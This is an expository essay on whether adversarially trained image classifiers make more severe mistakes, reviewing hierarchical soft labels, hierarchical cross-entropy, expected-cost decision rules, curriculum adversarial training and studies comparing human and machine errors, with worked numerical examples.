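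The theorem covers two classes, but suppose, for illustration only, that there are three. "Wolf" is at the origin, "dog" is 1.5 away along a direction with variance 1, and "truck" is 0.3 away along a direction with variance 0.01. Let 1/λ be 0.5.

| | Direction separating wolf and dog | Direction separating wolf and truck |
|---|---|---|
| Variance learned by standard training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance learned by adversarial training | 1.87 | 0.58 |
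| Offset of the wrong class | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Squared distance after standard training | 2.25 | 9 |
| Squared distance after adversarial training | 1.21 | 0.16 |

The wrong class nearest to "wolf" is "dog" after standard training and "truck" after adversarial training. The direction that separates wolves from trucks is reliable but faint, so the robust classifier must mostly ignore it. By the same formula, the order of the two classes changes once the l2 budget passes about 0.11, and the table corresponds to a budget of about 0.75. The theorem holds only below some budget that Ilyas and colleagues do not specify, so 0.75 may be outside its range.

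The same arithmetic would make mistakes milder if "dog" and "truck" changed places, so the model explains why the nearest wrong class can change but not why mistakes should become more severe. For them to become more severe, unrelated classes would have to differ mainly in faint, reliable patterns, and related classes in broad features that vary a lot within each class. It is an open question whether real photographs are like that. Real networks also don't represent each class as a Gaussian with the same spread, as the model does.

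The model also shows that a robust network can make strange mistakes and still have gradients that look sensible. Another of its theorems is that, in the worst case, adversarial training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the class centres. A perturbation along that line shows how the classes differ on average, but it doesn't determine which of several wrong classes is nearest.

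### Could the features play no special role?

The difference in severity might come from the robust network's lower accuracy on unaltered images, or from the two networks getting different images wrong under attack, rather than from non-robust features. If so, the difference should disappear when equally accurate networks are compared on images that both get wrong. I would treat this as the default explanation until someone makes that comparison, because it requires no assumption about what faint patterns mean.

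### An experiment to separate the explanations

A more direct test would compare a network trained only on robust features with one trained only on non-robust features. The closest datasets for this are the robustified and random-label sets of Ilyas and colleagues, but their CIFAR-10 versions have too few classes. CIFAR-100, with its 20 superclasses, would be better.

The networks would need the same accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, training on the robustified set gave much higher accuracy than training on the random-label set, so the robustified set would have to be smaller. The researchers would also train a standard network as a control, using few enough ordinary images to match the others' accuracy. They would then measure the severity of mistakes on images that all the networks get wrong, and repeat the training several times. Random labels are better than shifted ones for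 this test, even though they leak some robust features. With shifted labels, the visible content biases the network's mistakes towards the class the researchers chose, so the choice of shift would partly determine the severity.

| Explanation | What the network trained on non-robust features should do |
|---|---|
| Entanglement | Choose classes with similar small parts, such as noses or wheels |
| Shared texture | Choose classes with similar texture, even if their shapes differ |
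| Changed distances | Rank wrong classes differently from the robust network, with milder or more severe mistakes depending on the data |
| No special role | Make mistakes about as severe as those of the other networks |

The entanglement and shared-texture explanations could both be true, and they may be hard to tell apart in photographs of animals. The experiment also depends on how well the two training sets separate the features, which is doubtful for the robustified set. Even so, equally severe mistakes from the two networks would count against any special role for non-robust features, while clearly milder mistakes from the non-robust network would be hard to attribute to accuracy. Two searches of online preprints found no report of this experiment, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

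## Can training make mistakes more sensible?

Ordinary training gives a network no information about which wrong classes are worse. The loss for a picture of a wolf is −log p(wolf), which depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "dog" or to "truck". Researchers have tried adding the missing information to the labels, the loss, the final decision and adversarial training.

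### Hierarchy in the labels or the loss

*Making Better Mistakes* proposes two changes to ordinary training. The first, soft labels, gives every class A a share of the credit for an image whose true class is C:

y(A) = exp(−β · d(A, C)) / Σ exp(−β · d(B, C))

The sum runs over all classes B, and d is the LCA height of two classes divided by the height of the tree. A smaller β gives related classes a larger share of the label. In the tree that contains only wolf, dog and truck, a β of 5 makes the label for a wolf 62% "wolf", 38% "dog" and 0.4% "truck". A β of 30 makes it 95% "wolf" and 5% "dog".

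The second change, hierarchical cross-entropy, treats a prediction as a chain of choices from the broadest category down to the class. It adds up the loss from each choice:

−Σ λ(Cₗ) · log p(Cₗ | Cₗ₊₁), with λ(C) = exp(−α · h(C))

C₀ is the true class, C₁ is the category directly above it, and so on up to the top of the tree. The depth h(C) counts links from the top, so a positive α gives the broad choices more weight than the fine ones. The three-class tree has only two choices, first animal or truck and then wolf or dog. The table shows the loss for two predictions that give "wolf" the same probability.

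| | Leans towards "dog" | Leans towards "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of wolf, dog, truck | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Ordinary loss | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

The researchers tested a mild and a strong setting of each method on the two datasets with deep hierarchies.

| Training | tieredImageNet-H: error rate | Mean severity | iNaturalist 2019: error rate | Mean severity |
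|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 44.0% | 2.43 |
| Soft labels, mild | 31.7% | 6.98 | 44.0% | 2.35 |
| Soft labels, strong | 37.3% | 6.62 | 55.5% | 2.10 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, mild | 32.3% | 6.87 | 44.0% | 2.33 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 52.1% | 2.16 |

The strong settings lower accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, and most of the apparent reduction in severity comes from additional mild mistakes. On iNaturalist, the mild settings reduced severity without lowering accuracy, but that improvement may depend on a weak baseline. When Karthik and colleagues repeated the training with a different way of cropping the images, the ordinary network became more accurate (59.6%) than the one with mild soft labels (58.2%). Its average distance over all images was also slightly lower, at 0.960 against 0.976.

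Both methods train the whole network, so they can change which features it uses, but neither loss favours robust features. A network could match a soft label equally well using a faint texture that wolves and dogs share or the shape of their ears. The networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and may have kept many of their original features.

In the control experiment, shuffling the tree made the distances worse but, oddly, gave higher accuracy than the real tree in several settings. In *Making Better Mistakes*, the researchers speculate that a hierarchy tied to appearance may stop a network from learning convenient correlations that raise accuracy but generalise badly. If so, the hierarchy would affect which features the network learns. They also suspect a connection with the conflict between accuracy and adversarial robustness.

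### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Karthik and colleagues leave the network alone and change how it picks an answer. Instead of the most probable class, they choose the class k with the lowest expected cost:

R(k) = Σ cost(k, j) · p(j)

The sum runs over the possible true classes j, and the cost is the LCA height of k and j. The rule is decades old, and applying it to a trained network takes a few lines of code.

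Suppose a network gives "truck" a probability of 0.36, "cat" 0.34 and "dog" 0.30. The penalty is 1 for confusing a cat with a dog and 4 for confusing either with a truck.

| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Truck | 4 × 0.34 + 4 × 0.30 = 2.56 |
| Cat | 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.30 = 1.74 |
| Dog | 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.34 = 1.78 |

The rule selects "cat", although "truck" is the most probable single class, because the image is more likely to show an animal than a truck and choosing the wrong animal carries only a small penalty.

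This works only when the network is unsure. Karthik and colleagues prove that the rule never changes an answer with a probability above 0.5, whatever the shape of the tree. To see why, let i be the most probable class, j any other class, and h the height of their lowest common ancestor. If the true class is outside that ancestor's branch, i and j are equally severe mistakes. True classes inside the branch add at least h · p(i) to the expected severity of choosing j, because i itself may be the true class. They add at most h · (1 − p(i)) to the expected severity of choosing i, because no class in the branch is further from i than h. If p(i) is above 0.5, h · (1 − p(i)) is smaller than h · p(i), so i always has the lower expected severity.

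The rule could therefore make some mistakes caused by non-robust features less serious, but not the confident ones. In the earlier example of a perturbed cat, network A had logits of 2.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 2.8 for "truck", or probabilities of about 21%, 34% and 46%. With the costs above, the rule changes the answer from "truck" to "dog". If the perturbation had raised the "truck" logit to 5.0, "truck" would have a probability of 88% and the rule would keep it. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so it will often produce confident mistakes like this.

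Modern networks are often this confident on ordinary images too. Karthik and colleagues found that the rule reduced the average distance of the top answer only slightly on both datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved the order of the classes below the top one much more, and there it clearly beat the methods that use the hierarchy in training.

It also needs reliable probabilities, which soft labels make harder to get. A network that learned the soft label for wolves perfectly would give "wolf" a probability of only 62%, even for an unmistakable wolf. On tieredImageNet-H, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for the ordinary network and 59 points for the network trained with strong soft labels. Rescaling the logits afterwards reduced the 59-point gap to 11 points.

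### Hierarchy in adversarial training

Jeanneret and colleagues combined adversarial training with a curriculum that moves from coarse classes to fine ones. The network first learns to separate the broadest branches of the biological tree in iNaturalist-H. At each later stage, the researchers replace every class with its subclasses, give each subclass its parent's last-layer weights, and train the whole network further. The network reaches individual species after 35% of the training steps.

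According to their summary, the curriculum on average raised accuracy under attack by 1.85 percentage points and lowered mean severity by 0.17. The accuracy gains they list for their three types of hierarchical attack are 1.45, 1.72 and 1.91 points, which suggests that the typical gain was slightly smaller. Accuracy also rose and mean severity fell on unaltered images.

The network made fewer mistakes and its mistakes were milder, so the averaging problem can't explain this improvement. The curriculum networks had more attack steps per image in the main comparison, but in a second comparison with equal settings, the gain on unaltered images was larger, from 29.6% to 34.1%. Copying the parent's weights contributed little, since the result was still 34.0% when each last layer started from scratch. Most of the benefit must come from learning the coarse classes first. Jeanneret and colleagues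 think this makes the network represent related species in similar ways, which would change its features and not just its final choice.

The improvement is small compared with the drawbacks of adversarial training. *Making Better Mistakes* used the same dataset, architecture and number of training steps for its ordinary network, but a different set of test images.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Mean severity |
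|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 2.43 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 4/255 | 31.4% | 3.21 |
| The same budget, with curriculum | 32.8% | 3.04 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 6/255 | 24.9% | 3.44 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 8/255 | 19.7% | 3.76 |

Even with the curriculum, the adversarially trained network made more mistakes than the ordinary one, and more severe ones. Severity also rose with the training budget, as expected if losing non-robust features makes mistakes worse. This agrees with the 2022 result of Abreu and colleagues on unaltered images. But accuracy fell at the same time, so we can't tell from the table whether mistakes became more severe because the network lost non-robust features or because it became less accurate.

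It does show that the additional mistakes were not mild. If the network with a budget of 4/255 also made all of the ordinary network's mistakes, at the same severity, its additional mistakes would need an average height of 4.6 out of a possible 7.

### One network for the superclass, others for the class

Ma and colleagues divide the task among several networks. For CIFAR-100, one network assigns an image to one of the 20 superclasses, and each of 20 others assigns it to one of the five classes within a superclass. If the superclass network gives the large carnivores a probability of 0.6 and the carnivore network gives "wolf" 0.7, the probability of "wolf" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. They adversarially trained each network separately, so the design changes the features as well as the final choice. The superclass network needs only features that separate broad groups.

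They also tried a simpler method, training a single network on attacks aimed at random classes outside the true superclass. This teaches the network to resist severe mistakes, so it makes more intuitive sense than the method of Abreu and colleagues, who did nearly the opposite by targeting related classes.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-100. The last column shows the share of 1,000 images that withstood an attack with a budget of 8/255, in which the attacker tried every class outside the true superclass.

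| Network | Correct class | Wrong superclass | Share of mistakes in right superclass | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.2% | 17.4% | 35% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.6% | 30.2% | 27% | 24.0% |
| Adversarially trained on distant targets | 64.7% | 25.0% | 29% | 21.0% |
| Separate networks, adversarially trained | 48.5% | 33.8% | 34% | 24.4% |

The gain from separate networks, 24.4% against 24.0%, is only four images, though Ma and colleagues describe it as significant. With TRADES in place of ordinary adversarial training, the difference was one image. The gain came with a ten-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images. The share of mistakes in the right superclass rose from 27% to 34% because the separate networks added many of these milder mistakes, but they also put more images in the wrong superclass.

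Training on distant targets was six points more accurate on unaltered images than ordinary adversarial training, and it put fewer of those images in the wrong superclass. But it was weaker against the attack that tried every distant class, and Ma and colleagues argue that only the strongest attack gives a fair measure of robustness.

The first two rows of the table also bear on whether adversarial training makes mistakes worse. Ma and colleagues used the same dataset, architecture and number of epochs as Abreu and colleagues. The accuracy figures in these rows imply that 35% of the standard network's mistakes stayed in the right superclass, compared with 27% of the adversarially trained network's, which would support the 2022 result. However, the paper separately lists these shares as 33.7% and 35.6%, which would contradict it.

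The accuracy figures can't settle the question because they are also flawed. Most of the results for attack budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are identical to the last digit. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the listed accuracies are 84.5% for the standard network, 83.8% for the adversarially trained one and 77.4% for TRADES. Overall, the results weakly suggest that standard networks make milder mistakes.

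### More data and other training objectives

The evidence is mixed on whether networks make more sensible mistakes simply by becoming better at recognising images. *Making Better Mistakes* found that the error rate of well-known ImageNet architectures had fallen sharply over the years, while the mean severity of their mistakes had barely changed. Peychev and colleagues, who sorted mistakes in much more detail, found that the proportion of severe ones does fall as accuracy rises.

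Another way to judge a mistake is to ask whether people make it too. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Some of the networks had trained on far more images than the roughly one million in ImageNet. CLIP, for example, learned to match 400 million images with their captions.

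On five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were still more accurate than the networks. On these sets, the errors of more accurate networks fell more often on the same images as people's errors, and networks trained on very large datasets came closest to the human pattern. On the other 12 sets, which include changes in contrast and added noise, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors.

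CLIP scored especially well, so the researchers tried to find out why. The amount of data was probably not the whole reason, because a network trained on 300 million images without captions was very accurate but made different mistakes from people. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with CLIP's labels was no more robust to the alterations than an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did badly on the altered pictures, and the researchers found that the objective helped only in combination with CLIP's transformer architecture.

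Most of the other networks made mistakes on largely the same images, regardless of architecture or objective. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. As evidence, they report that two identical networks trained on very different data agreed less than two different architectures trained on the same data. So changing the data probably changes the features a network relies on. Their experiments don't show whether the new features are more robust to small perturbations.

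In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used misclassification agreement to compare the choice of wrong class, in addition to measuring error consistency. They reused the human answers from 2021 but grouped the alterations by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Otherwise, a difference between blur and noise could simply reflect that one was harder. They excluded the most extreme alterations, where people were only guessing.

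Each network's score was the average of the two measures, divided by the same average between people. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks were nearly as similar under moderate alterations but fell behind under severe ones, where their agreement with people on the wrong class was very low. Vision transformers showed the reverse pattern.

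No model came near the level of agreement between people on this combined score. The gap was smaller for the choice of wrong class alone, where several models approached the human level under moderate changes in contrast and moderate filtering of coarse or fine detail. Moderately altered pictures seem to contain features that mislead both people and networks.

Xu and colleagues suggest that language may make vision-language models' confusions more like those of humans. That is plausible, but these models also differ from the others in their training data, and the researchers did not vary language and training data separately. They tested versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old, so newer models may well do better.

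### Which mistakes should training prevent?

The methods that use a hierarchy are all based on the assumption that mistakes are better when they are closer in meaning to the correct label. Abreu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a home robot is sent for cough syrup. The robot may lose more of its user's trust by bringing prescription drugs than by bringing apple juice, although the drugs are closer in meaning to cough syrup. The user would notice the juice at once but might take the drugs by mistake.

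Distances in a class hierarchy, such as LCA height, also give a mistake and its reverse the same score, even though one is often more harmful than the other. *Making Better Mistakes* mentions a self-driving car that mistakes a person for a tree. The car might fail to stop in time, whereas mistaking a tree for a person would at worst make it brake unnecessarily.

One could replace the hierarchy with a table of penalties based on harm, but a network may not learn it easily. The experiments with shuffled trees suggest that training works poorly when the desired relationships have little to do with appearance, and a bottle of medicine can look much like a bottle of something else. Abreu and colleagues suggest that non-robust features might carry semantic information that doesn't match visual similarity, but their staged training didn't test this. A robot that depended on such features would also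 be easy to attack.

The expected-cost rule can use any table of costs without retraining. Suppose the robot gives a bottle a 90% chance of being cough syrup, 8% of being prescription drugs and 2% of being juice. The cost is 20 for bringing the drugs by mistake, 1 for bringing juice and 1 for leaving the cough syrup behind. The expected cost is 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.62 for bringing the bottle and 0.90 for leaving it, so the robot should leave it, or ask. The proof that the rule never overturns an answer with a probability above 0.5 assumes that the costs come from a tree, so it doesn't apply here.

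The rule still depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. If a non-robust pattern on the bottle's label lowered the classifier's probability for prescription drugs from 8% to 1% and raised its probability for cough syrup to 97%, the expected cost of bringing the bottle would drop to 0.22, and the robot would bring it.
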